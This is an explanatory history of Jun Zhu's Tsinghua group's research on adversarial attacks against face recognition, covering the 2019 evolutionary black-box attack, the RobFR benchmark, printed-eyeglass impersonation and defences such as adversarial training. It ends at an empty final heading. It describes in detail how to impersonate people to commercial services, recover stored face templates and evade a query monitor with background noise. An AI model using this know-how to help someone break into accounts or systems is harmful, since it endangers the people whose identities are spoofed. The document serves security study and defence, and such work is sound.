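# Jun Zhu's group on attacking and testing face recognition, 2019 to 2026

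## Before 2019: how face recognition works and how it was attacked

Face recognition uses a computer to match faces in images to people. Customers use it to unlock phones and pay in shops, and border posts and police forces use it to check people's identities or search for people. Deep neural networks have done the matching since about 2014. As with neural networks for other image tasks, a small, deliberate change to an image, often too slight to see, can make them give a wrong answer. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing was publishing attacks that use adversarial examples, and defences against them, by 2017, and began working on face recognition in 2019.

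Zhu is a machine-learning researcher who earned both his degrees at Tsinghua, completing his doctorate in 2009, and then spent two years as a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Tsinghua University's *Jun Zhu* page. He holds a chair in the computer science department, and Tsinghua University (2026) also lists him as associate dean of its AI college. His doctoral students led much of the work on faces. Yinpeng Dong, first author of the 2019 face attack, finished his doctorate under Zhu in 2022 and became an assistant professor at the AI college in 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG* page. Xiao Yang, first author of the later RobFR benchmark, earned a doctorate in the group in 2023, also according to Tsinghua University.

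The group's early results concerned ordinary photographs of objects and animals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Teams sent in attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 images that no entrant had seen. The Tsinghua team won both attack contests and the defence contest. Its defence, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), cleaned each image before the classifier received it. An ordinary denoiser removed much of the noise, but the remainder grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until the answer was wrong. So the team trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's internal response to the clean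 image instead of its pixels. Dong's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), treats the attacks on photographs and the attack on faces as parts of one programme to find where models fail and measure how easily they do.

### From a photograph to a yes or no

Face recognition covers two tasks. Face verification means checking whether two images show the same person, as when a phone compares its user's face with the owner's. Face identification means finding the person in an image among a gallery of stored faces, as when a door camera compares a visitor's face with photos of staff.

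In both verification and identification, software first finds the face in the picture, crops it and aligns it. A network then converts the cropped image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Training moves vectors from the same person's photographs closer together and those from different people's further apart. For verification, the system compares the distance between two vectors with a threshold. For identification, it finds the nearest vector in the gallery, and an operator may also require that match to meet a threshold.

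Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, write the verification rule as follows. If a and b are the feature vectors of two images, the distance is D = ‖a − b‖², and the answer is "same person" when D is below the threshold. The networks usually scale every vector to length 1, which makes the distance easy to rewrite:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a·b) = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so D runs from 0 to 4.

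For ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, the benchmark's distance threshold is 1.432. Suppose photographs of two strangers have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Their distance is 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, which is above the threshold, so the system classifies them as different people. If an attacker alters one photograph so that the cosine rises to 0.35, the distance falls to 1.30 and the system classifies them as the same person. Any cosine above 0.284 would have been enough, so the altered face can be far from a perfect match with the victim's, which would have a cosine of 1.

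The threshold depends on the model and on whoever runs it. Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold with the standard test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of about 13,000 photographs. ArcFace judged 99.5% of the pairs correctly at its threshold. The thresholds for the fifteen research models run from 1.083 to 1.683, which correspond to cosines of about 0.46 and 0.16. A bank could well choose a stricter threshold than a researcher would. If it chose 1.20, it would reject the altered photograph above, at 1.30, but it would also turn away more of its real customers.

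### What attackers want and what they can see

Dodging means trying not to be recognised. In verification, the attacker alters a photograph so that its distance from another photograph of the same person exceeds the threshold. In identification, the system only has to name someone else or find no match. A fugitive might want this, and so might an ordinary person who objects to being tracked by cameras in shops. Impersonation means trying to pass as one chosen person, most obviously to get into that person's phone, account or building. It is generally harder than dodging because the altered image has to match a particular person. Researchers usually set a perturbation budget for both attacks, which is the largest change to the image that the attacker may make. Without a budget, an impersonator could submit a photograph of the victim.

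How the attacker finds the right change depends on what they can learn about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, so they can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase or decrease the distance. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in the useful direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. Some systems return a number with each answer, such as a similarity score or a probability. In a score-based attack, the attacker changes the image slightly, submits it, and checks whether the score improved. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final answer, "same person" or "different people". This is much harder because almost every small change leaves the answer the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to change the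 image in. The group's 2019 attack on face recognition is decision-based.

A transfer attack needs no outputs from the target. The attacker prepares the image on a substitute model they have full access to, then tries it on the target. This can work because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but it is unreliable. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to nearly all, depending on the models and the data.

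Zhu's group had worked on this problem for the 2017 contest. Repeated gradient steps tend to fit the image too closely to the substitute model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, therefore had each step follow a running total of the earlier gradients, which smooths out changes of direction specific to one model. They made adversarial examples on an image classifier called Inception v3 and tried them on its successor, Inception v4. Plain repeated steps fooled the successor 22.8% of the time and the momentum version 48.8%, while both fooled the original every time. The momentum version fooled one model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, only 7.8% of the time. The team fooled such models more often by preparing each image on several substitutes at once.

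In a digital attack, the attacker can change any pixel in the image file. A physical attack changes only what is in front of the camera, so the resulting image also depends on the lens, lighting and angle.

### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Later work on faces starts from an attack developed at Carnegie Mellon. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) designed coloured patterns for the front of a pair of glasses, so that the wearer would dodge recognition or pass as someone else. They attacked three identification networks. One was an existing network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. They trained the other two, for 10 and 143 people, so that the faces on file would include members of their own team. All the main experiments were white-box.

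In the first tests, which were digital, the attack could change any pixel of the face. Dodging and impersonation both succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel on what is normally a 255-step scale. Nobody could wear such a small change, because printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times as large. The researchers then confined the change to the glasses, about 6.5% of the image, but allowed strong, visible colours. Dodging still worked every time on all three networks. Impersonation worked every time on the two smaller networks and in 91.67% of attempts on the celebrity network.

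For the physical tests, they needed a pattern that would still work when printed and worn on a moving head. They searched for one that worked across many photographs of the wearer, shifted and tilted it at random during the search, and penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that their inkjet could not reproduce. Printing the front of the glasses cost about 22 cents. The first three authors wore the glasses and stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, keeping neutral expressions and varying their pose slightly.

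Dodging succeeded in at least 97% of the photographs for five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, normal-sized glasses failed completely, but a larger pair covering 10% of the image succeeded in 80% of the photographs. The researchers suspected that this wearer was hard to hide because he was the only one of the ten people on file who wore glasses in the training photographs.

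Impersonation results varied much more. The last column below counts only photographs in which the network's confidence in the target also passed a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

| Network | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Second author | First author | 88% | 75% |
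| 10 people | First author | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The test used only three wearers and six randomly drawn targets, and the conditions in the room favored the attack. Still, the network identified a 41-year-old man as Milla Jovovich in most photographs of him wearing a pattern printed on paper. This showed that a worn pattern could fool a face recognition network. After 2016, the open questions were which networks such patterns could fool and under what conditions.

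The search for a pattern used the gradients of the network under attack, which companies selling face recognition do not release. Sharif and colleagues made a first attempt without gradients on Face++, a commercial cloud service. They uploaded their ten-person training set, had the service build a recogniser from it, and then searched for glasses by repeatedly moving a swarm of 25 candidate patterns towards the best found so far. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The average of 25, for one pair, equals the size of the swarm, which suggests that one of the random starting patterns had already worked. The attack was score-based, because the service returned its three likeliest names with a confidence score for each. It was also purely digital, since nobody printed the glasses, and the gallery held only ten people, so it was still some way from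 breaking into a payment system.

Other researchers developed physical attacks further over the next two years. In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to produce the glasses. *Invisible Mask* (2018) replaced the printed pattern with infrared light, which cameras detect but bystanders cannot see, from a device small enough to go unnoticed. In tests on a large dataset, the search for a pattern that infrared light could produce succeeded more than 70% of the time. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) objected that existing attacks relied mainly on white-box access, whereas most real systems hide their internals and return only a final answer. The Face++ test did not rely on white-box access, and Face++ fit their description of most real systems.

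### The system around the matcher

An attack on a deployed system has to get through more than the network and its threshold. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe a system as a camera, followed by software that cleans up and aligns the image, and then the recognition model. A physical attack enters before the camera, while a digital attack enters after it, so a digital attacker needs some way to feed the system a file.

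Attackers can also target face detection, the step that finds a face in the picture, because software cannot recognise a face it never finds. Sharif and colleagues attacked the Viola-Jones detector, then the most common one. They hid 19 of 20 faces by altering the pixels of the face, often with changes that anyone would notice. When they added accessories such as a wig and a winter hat before altering the image, they hid all 20 with much smaller changes. These tests were digital only.

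Many systems also run liveness detection, which checks that the camera is seeing a living face and not a photograph, a mask or a replayed video. This works well against the simplest form of impersonation, holding up a picture of the victim. But a test for life alone may not reject someone wearing patterned glasses, because the wearer is alive and can blink and turn their head on request. The 2016 experiments did not test this, because the researchers fed the photographs directly into the networks.

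An attacker's chances also depend on how many attempts the system allows. At the 16% success rates in the table, five tries would give the attacker a 58% chance of getting in at least once, if the system had no confidence threshold and each try were independent. Locking the system after two or three failures would lower that chance considerably. Cloud services also have limits, but looser ones. Face++ allowed each user 50,000 free queries a month, several hundred times what the attack on it had needed.

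For these reasons, "a commercial system" in this literature can mean either a company's cloud interface or a complete product, such as a phone's face unlock or a payment app. Wang and colleagues separate tests on complete products from laboratory tests, in which researchers photograph a subject and submit the pictures to an open model or a cloud interface. The cloud interface accepts any image file a user sends, so an attacker can submit an altered photograph to the company's real matcher without having to get it through a customer's camera.

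## 2019: an attack that needs only yes-or-no answers

An attacker who sees only final answers learns almost nothing by making small changes to their own photograph. Dong and colleagues therefore started with an image that already got the wrong answer, such as a photograph of the victim, and gradually changed it to look like the attacker's photograph, checking at each step that the answer was still wrong. The finished image looks like the attacker, but the system identifies it as the victim. They called this the evolutionary attack because each new image is a random variation on the last and is kept only if it is better.

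### The search

Call the attacker's original photograph x and the altered image x*. The attack looks for the x* that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L(x*) = D(x*, x) if the system answers wrongly, and infinity if it answers correctly

D is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each image treated as a list of pixel values. Which answer counts as wrong depends on whether the attacker's aim is dodging or impersonation. L is infinite when the answer is correct, so the search never moves to an image that fails. The attacker has a working adversarial example from the start, and further queries only make the change harder to see.

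A dodger can start from random noise, but an impersonator starts from a photograph of the victim. In the main experiments, this was the same photograph the system had on file, which an attacker would seldom have. At their reviewers' request, Dong and colleagues repeated the test with a different photograph of the victim and got almost the same result.

Each query then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random change, with one number for each cell of a coarse grid.
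2. Keep about one in twenty of these numbers, set the rest to zero, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
3. Add a pull towards the original photograph, equal to μ(x − current image), where μ sets the strength of the pull.
4. Add the total to the current image and submit it. If the new image is closer to the original and still fools the system, it becomes the current image. If not, throw it away.

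### Why the search needs a pull

A random change without the pull would almost never help. The images in these experiments are 112 × 112 pixels in three colours, so each has n = 37,632 values. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the line back to the original, and a step at right angles to that line moves the image further away.

Theorem 1 in the paper puts a ceiling on the chance p that an unpulled step succeeds:

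p ≤ 4 λmax d² / (σ² λmin² n²)

Here d is the current distance from the original and σ is the step size. The covariance matrix describes how widely the random numbers vary and how they vary together, and λmax and λmin are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. At the start the numbers vary equally and independently, so both eigenvalues are 1. Dong and colleagues set σ to 0.01 × d, so d cancels out and the ceiling becomes 40,000/n². For n = 37,632, that is about 1 in 35,000. An attacker with 10,000 queries would probably use them all without finding an improvement.

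The real chance is lower still. The proof relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and so allows for more extreme values than a bell curve produces. Much smaller steps would succeed more often, but each would gain very little.

If the pull is too strong, the image soon reaches the region where the system answers correctly, and if it is too weak, the image hardly moves. So the attack multiplies μ by exp(success rate − 1/5), using the success rate of the last several steps. If half of them succeeded, the pull grows by 35%. If none did, it shrinks by 18%.

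### Searching fewer numbers

The coarse grid has 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 numbers instead of 37,632. The image stays at full resolution, but neighbouring pixels change together, so there are far fewer combinations to try.

The attack also learns which parts of the grid are worth changing. For each grid number i it stores a variance cᵢ, which sets how widely that number varies, and after every successful step it makes two updates:

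pᵢ ← 0.99 pᵢ + 0.141 zᵢ/σ

cᵢ ← 0.999 cᵢ + 0.001 pᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the random change that has just succeeded, and pᵢ is a record of earlier successes in which older ones count less. If successful steps keep changing a number in the same direction, pᵢ and the variance grow, and later steps change that number more. The standard version of this technique, covariance matrix adaptation, also tracks how each pair of numbers varies together. The full matrix would have about 37 million entries here, so Dong and colleagues kept only its diagonal, which holds the 6,075 variances.

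Each step changes only about 304 of the 6,075 numbers, and those with larger variances are more likely to be chosen. The reasoning is that changing a fraction of the pixels is often enough to fool a network.

### Results on three open models

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three published face recognition models, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. They used photographs from two public collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild and MegaFace. For verification, they took 500 pairs from each collection for dodging and another 500 for impersonation. The three models had judged all of these pairs correctly.

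They compared it with three earlier attacks that also use only final answers. The Boundary method moves at random along the border between right and wrong answers. The Optimization method looks for the direction in which that border is nearest, and for each direction it tries, it has to locate the border by repeatedly halving a search interval. The third method estimates probabilities from batches of answers. It needed more than 1,000 queries for a single step and did worst throughout.

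Every attack ends with an image that fools the model, so the attacks are compared by how much they change the image. The measure is mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying its square root by 255 gives a typical change in grey levels, the 255 steps between black and white. The table shows the results of impersonation attacks on ArcFace in verification on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with grey levels in brackets.

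| Method | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 2.0 × 10⁻² (36) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ (8.8) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ (1.1) |
| Optimization | 1.6 × 10⁻² (32) | 3.3 × 10⁻³ (14.6) | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ (2.2) |
| Evolutionary | 2.3 × 10⁻³ (12) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ (1.6) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ (0.9) |

At 10,000 queries, the Boundary method's error is about 31 times that of the evolutionary attack. At 100,000, it is only 1.4 times as large, and neither method's change to the image would be visible. So the evolutionary attack mainly saves queries. This matters in practice because the free monthly allowance of 50,000 queries on Face++ would have covered an attack of 10,000 queries but not one of 100,000. The results on MegaFace follow the same pattern.

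Even the worst of the 500 ArcFace impersonations had an error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ after 100,000 queries, or 2.7 grey levels. Identification was somewhat harder to attack than verification. Impersonating a chosen person in a gallery of 500 required an error of 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ at 10,000 queries, about twice as much as for verification. One likely reason is that the gallery also held another photograph of the real person, so the altered image had to match the target more closely than it matched that photograph.

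In verification, impersonation took slightly smaller changes than dodging on all three models at 10,000 queries, although impersonation is usually harder. PGD, a standard white-box attack, showed the same difference on CosFace, so the starting image doesn't seem to be the reason. PGD needed larger changes than the evolutionary attack did after 100,000 queries. But PGD is designed to find the most damaging change within a fixed size limit, not the smallest change that works, so this result doesn't mean that yes-or-no answers are more useful than gradients.

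Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With the pull alone, the error for impersonating ArcFace at 10,000 queries was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, less than a quarter of the Boundary method's. Learning the variances lowered it only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and using them to choose which numbers to change lowered it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Of the three additions, the coarse grid reduced the error most, to 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. A 15 × 15 × 3 grid was too coarse, and the search improved quickly at first but ended with relatively large changes.

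### The test on Tencent's service

Dong and colleagues then attacked a commercial system, the face verification service on Tencent's AI Open Platform, which returned a similarity score for two uploaded photographs. They chose 10 pairs of strangers from Labeled Faces in the Wild and allowed each attack at most 10,000 queries. The evolutionary attack ended with an average error of 2.54 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.63 × 10⁻² for the Boundary method and 1.71 × 10⁻² for the Optimization method. These errors correspond to about 13 grey levels for the evolutionary attack and 33 for each of the other two. The third comparison method never produced a working image.

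This shows that the search can work on a commercial matcher whose internals the attacker cannot see. It is weak evidence about how easily someone could break into a real account. The sample was only ten pairs, and the success of all ten attacks means little because the search starts from an image of the victim and never moves to one that fails. The size of the change matters more. It was about 65 times the error on ArcFace with the same number of queries, and roughly equal to the error on ArcFace after only 1,000 queries. Dong and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their cut-off may have been stricter than ArcFace's threshold, or the service may have processed the uploads in a way that removed part of the change.

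They also uploaded the images as files, so the attack didn't have to work through a camera or pass a liveness check. A change of 13 grey levels would be hard to preserve in a printed photograph. In the 2016 eyeglass experiments, printing and scanning alone introduced a larger error.

The service also returned scores rather than yes-or-no answers. Dong and colleagues converted them by counting any score above 90, a cut-off they chose themselves, as "same person". A real attacker would have used the scores, and later work shows how useful they are. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, sent 100 chosen faces to Amazon's Rekognition service and used the scores to estimate the feature vector of the enrolled face. A second network then turned that vector back into a picture. The picture passed as the victim 92.8% of the time at a cut-off of 99, the setting Amazon recommends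 for police work. A related attack by Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, sent its 100 faces in a single batch and succeeded more than 93% of the time at Amazon's default cut-off. Both attacks produce a new face, whereas Dong's had to keep the image close to a given photograph.

Dong did most of the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, where three of the co-authors also worked, so this was not an attack by outsiders. But an ordinary user of the service could have done everything the paper describes. In the paper, Dong and colleagues call the work the first attempt to attack face recognition using only final answers. On their conference poster, they claimed more broadly to be the first to study black-box attacks on face recognition, which overlooks the Face++ test of 2016.

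### Wasted queries and suspicious ones

The evolutionary attack became a standard test. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a collection of black-box attacks for comparing methods, includes it, and researchers have also used it to test defences. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measures a defence by how large the error remains after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

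Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*, criticised the method for using queries on the background, which has little to do with who is in the picture. They fitted a three-dimensional model to the face and restricted the changes to its surface. They attacked a version of ArcFace and counted the queries needed to reduce the total change to a fixed size, equivalent to about 2.6 grey levels. For impersonation, the original attack needed 7,323 queries on average and the face-only version 6,277. For dodging, they also reused changes that had worked on similar faces, and the number fell from 6,445 to 4,275.

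These reductions are useful, but the attack still takes thousands of queries. The original attack also compared well with two newer general methods, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which needed 8,538 and 9,076 queries for the same impersonation task. In Byun's impersonation test, the original attack's changes averaged about 2.4 grey levels after 10,000 queries. Dong reported 1.6 on a different version of the model, so Byun's test roughly reproduces the original result.

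Thousands of nearly identical pictures are also easy to notice. Byun and colleagues tested a monitor that compares each query with the last 100 and raises an alarm when too many look alike. Over a 10,000-query dodging attack, the evolutionary attack set off an average of 188 alarms out of a possible 200. They then evaded the monitor by adding random noise to the background, which hardly affects recognition, while altering the face. The monitor detected none of the 100 attacks that did this, but the changes to the pictures were more visible, at about 4.6 grey levels after 10,000 queries.

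### What newer attacks need

Most newer attacks that use only final answers target general image classifiers. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a classifier give one chosen wrong label, the counterpart of impersonation. Given one example picture of the target class and 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 40.2% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, compared with 35.5% for the best of five other attacks. With 30 example pictures, its success rate rose to 77.4%. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 51 grey levels, far more than the attack on ArcFace needed. Getting a classifier to choose one particular label out of 1,000 is probably harder than moving a pair of faces across a single threshold.

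Adversarial training made GuidedRay much less effective. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, the attack succeeded 81.0% of the time against an ordinary model and 5.7% of the time against an adversarially trained one, with the same limits on queries and pixel changes.

Attacks that accept any wrong label can work with fewer queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the original picture's frequency pattern to choose a promising first direction before sending any queries. They designed the method for small budgets, including fewer than 100 queries, and report that Blacklight, a monitor for suspicious queries, never detected it.

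Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, used yes-or-no answers from a face recognition system to recover the victim's stored feature vector. They first try strangers' vectors until the system accepts one by mistake. From there they move in random directions, using repeated halving to find the point in each direction where the answer changes. Each point gives one equation, and 512 equations let them solve for the 512 numbers in the stored vector. If the system wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 and each point takes 20 halvings, the attack needs about 1,000 + 20 × 512 = 11,240 queries. Adding a generator of face images cut the number to about 2,000.

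The recovered vector was almost exact in at least 97.6% of cases. But this attacker submits feature vectors directly and has a copy of the network that produces them. Someone who can only show a face to a camera or upload a photograph has neither advantage.

Even 2,000 attempts is far more than a login screen would normally allow. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) covers attacks limited to between 5 and 30 login attempts. The attacker prepares elsewhere, paying at most $100 for access to the public face recognition service that the target system uses. They then try faces designed to match many people, and get in more often than someone trying ordinary strangers' faces the same number of times.

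## 2020 and 2021: the RobFR benchmark

The 2019 experiments covered three open models, too few to show what makes one face recognition model harder to fool than another. To study that question, Zhu's group compared 15 models under the same attacks in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (July 2020). In September 2021 the group renamed the work RobFR and added nine models with defences and two commercial services.

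Yang and colleagues tested face verification with white-box attacks and transfer attacks, but not with attacks that rely on querying the target. The paper therefore does not include the 2019 attack or rank models against an attacker who sees only their outputs. The project's code page, ShawnXYang's *Face Robustness Benchmark (RobFR)*, lists an attack called "Evolutionary", so the software apparently includes the 2019 attack.

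### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of photo pairs that a model misclassifies after an attack with a given perturbation budget. It depends heavily on the budget. With a large budget, a white-box attack succeeds nearly every time against every undefended model, so the rate no longer shows which of them are more robust.

The median smallest perturbation avoids this problem. For each pair, Yang and colleagues raised the budget until the attack succeeded, then used ten steps of binary search to find the smallest budget that worked. The model's score is the median over all pairs, and a higher score means a more robust model.

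They also plotted the success rate against the budget. This required no further attacks, because the success rate at any budget is the share of pairs whose smallest perturbation is within that budget. The median smallest perturbation is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%.

The benchmark measures the size of a change in two ways, both on the 255-level scale. One is the largest change to any single pixel value. The other is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average over the whole image. The grey levels given above for the 2019 attack use this second measure.

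### White-box results

The main white-box attack takes 20 gradient steps. Each one moves every pixel value by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of D, the distance between the two feature vectors:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇D))

The clip operation keeps each pixel's change from the original within the budget. This version is for dodging, which increases D. For impersonation, the attacker subtracts the step instead.

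For nine of the 15 models, the table shows the median smallest perturbation, measured as the largest change to any pixel value. Models whose names end in IR share one network design but differ in their loss function, the formula that training minimises.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 27.9 | 1.159 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 28.1 | 1.301 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
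| ArcFace | 43.8 | 1.432 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 1.2 | 1.578 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 1.619 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 1.618 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Softmax-IR | 43.6 | 1.315 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| AM-IR | 43.6 | 1.083 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace-IR | 43.6 | 1.552 | 1.78 | 1.09 |

For half of the pairs, an attacker could dodge ArcFace by changing each pixel value by at most 1.53 levels out of 255, and could impersonate someone with changes of at most 1.20. Nobody would see such a change. The undefended models differed, but none had a median above 1.78 under this attack, so all of them were easy to fool.

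Yang and colleagues also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches directly for the smallest change. The original version uses a classifier's scores for each class. Verification models do not produce these scores, so they rewrote the attack to use the distance and the threshold. It needed a median root-mean-square change of 0.64 levels to impersonate someone to ArcFace, while the 2019 attack reached about 0.9 after 100,000 yes-or-no answers. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a median and the second comes from an average over different pairs, but it suggests that full access to the model mainly saves queries and does little to shrink the final change.

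### Do the tables support the conclusions?

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger networks resist attacks better and that lightweight ones do worse in every setting, but their own figures contradict the second claim. SphereFace has 23 times as many parameters as MobileFace, a network designed for phones, yet an attacker must change an image more to dodge MobileFace (1.44 against 1.06). For impersonation, the two are almost equal.

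Part of the reason may be that SphereFace has a lower threshold, which gives a dodging attack less distance to cover. Comparing the eight models trained with CosFace's loss function is a fairer test of size. The three with more than 20 million parameters have impersonation medians of 1.00 to 1.09, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 for the five with fewer than 4 million. The dodging medians overlap, at 1.30 to 1.78 for the large models and 1.17 to 1.44 for the small ones. Size therefore seems to help, but not by much.

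They also conclude that the network's design matters more than the loss function. This looks right for dodging, where the eight models with the same loss and different networks range from 1.17 to 1.78, while the five IR models, with the same network and different losses, range only from 1.41 to 1.78. But the loss function seems to matter more for impersonation, where the eight models range from 0.77 to 1.09 and the five IR models from 0.92 to 1.41.

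Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss function, because it includes only one copy of each model. AM-IR and CosFace-IR have the same network and, according to the paper's appendix, loss functions with the same formula. Yet their dodging medians are the lowest and the highest of the five IR models. The gap could come from the settings within the formula, some other detail of training, or chance.

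The third conclusion, that methods which made face recognition more accurate did not make it much more robust, is better supported. Softmax-IR, which uses the simplest loss function, was the hardest of the 15 models to fool with an impersonation attack. CosFace-IR was slightly more accurate on clean photographs (99.7% against 99.6%), but a smaller change to the photograph was enough to fool it.

In the white-box tests, 14 of the 15 undefended models, all except FaceNet, need a smaller change for impersonation than for dodging, although the paper calls impersonation harder. The 2019 attack showed a similar pattern. The thresholds are a likely cause. Two strangers' feature vectors are usually nearly at right angles to each other, which puts the distance between them near 2. With ArcFace's threshold of 1.432, an impersonator has to reduce that distance by only about 0.57. A threshold of 1.20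 would require a reduction of 0.80 and would make dodging easier. But thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because AM-IR has the lowest threshold and is still easier to attack by impersonation.

### Adversarial training and its price

Three of the nine defended models clean up or disturb the photograph before the network receives it, by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels, or resizing and padding it at random. The other six went through adversarial training. In each round, an attack changes the photographs by up to 8 levels, in nine steps of one level, to make the network misidentify the people in them. The network then learns from the altered photographs. Running an attack for every batch makes training much slower.

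The table compares five of the defences with Softmax-IR, the closest undefended model. PGD-AT and TRADES are forms of adversarial training. The middle columns give the medians under the 20-step attack, and the last column gives the root-mean-square change that the Carlini and Wagner attack needed for impersonation.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation, Carlini and Wagner |
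|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-IR, undefended | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.67 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.02 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.51 |

Adversarial training raised the medians to about 10 levels, six or seven times those of the undefended model. The gain was only about threefold when the attacker limited the root-mean-square change, because the training had used attacks that limited the change to each pixel value.

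But accuracy falls from 99.6% to 91.3% on the 6,000 pairs of the standard test, which raises the number of mistakes from 24 to 522. The four versions that Yang and colleagues trained with loss functions made for faces did even worse, at 85.0% to 88.9%. A bank could hardly use a model that makes more than 20 times as many mistakes with ordinary customers.

JPEG compression appears to help against only one of the two attacks. The other needed a slightly smaller change to fool the model with JPEG compression than with no defence. Random resizing appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, with nearly the same protection as PGD-AT in the last column and almost no loss of accuracy. Its true protection is probably lower, because an attacker can allow for the randomness by averaging the gradient over many random resizings, and the paper describes no such attack.

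### Landmark-guided cutout

For the transfer tests, Yang and colleagues used each of the 15 models in turn as the substitute, made images with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, and tried them on the other models. Images transferred best between models with similar networks or similar loss functions. Images made using FaceNet, which differs from the rest in both, transferred worst.

The group suspected that attacks prepared on one model work less well on others for face recognition than for ordinary image classification because face models differ in which parts of the picture they rely on. Maps of the regions that most influenced each model's output differed from model to model, even for the same photograph. An attack would then concentrate its changes where the first model is sensitive, and those changes might have little effect on another model.

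Landmark-guided cutout tries to prevent this. At each step of the attack:

1. Pick four facial landmarks at random, such as points around the eyes and nose.
2. Black out a square of 7 × 7 pixels around each, in a temporary copy of the image.
3. Calculate the gradient on that copy. It is zero inside the squares, so this step has to find useful changes elsewhere on the face.
4. Add the gradient to the running total of earlier gradients, as in the group's momentum attack of 2017, and change the full image accordingly.

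The black squares cover only 1.6% of the image and move at every step. The finished image has no squares, and its changes are spread over more of the face.

The method transferred better than the momentum attack alone, and Yang and colleagues improved two other transfer attacks by adding it to them. Hiding too much or too little of the face made the method weaker. The method also beat a version that hid one randomly placed square of 10 × 10 pixels. Yang and colleagues state that both versions hid the same area, but four squares of 7 × 7 cover 196 pixels and one of 10 × 10 covers 100, so either the four squares were smaller in this comparison or the areas differed. Work on such attacks has continued, for example in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

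### Microsoft, Tencent and the choice of threshold

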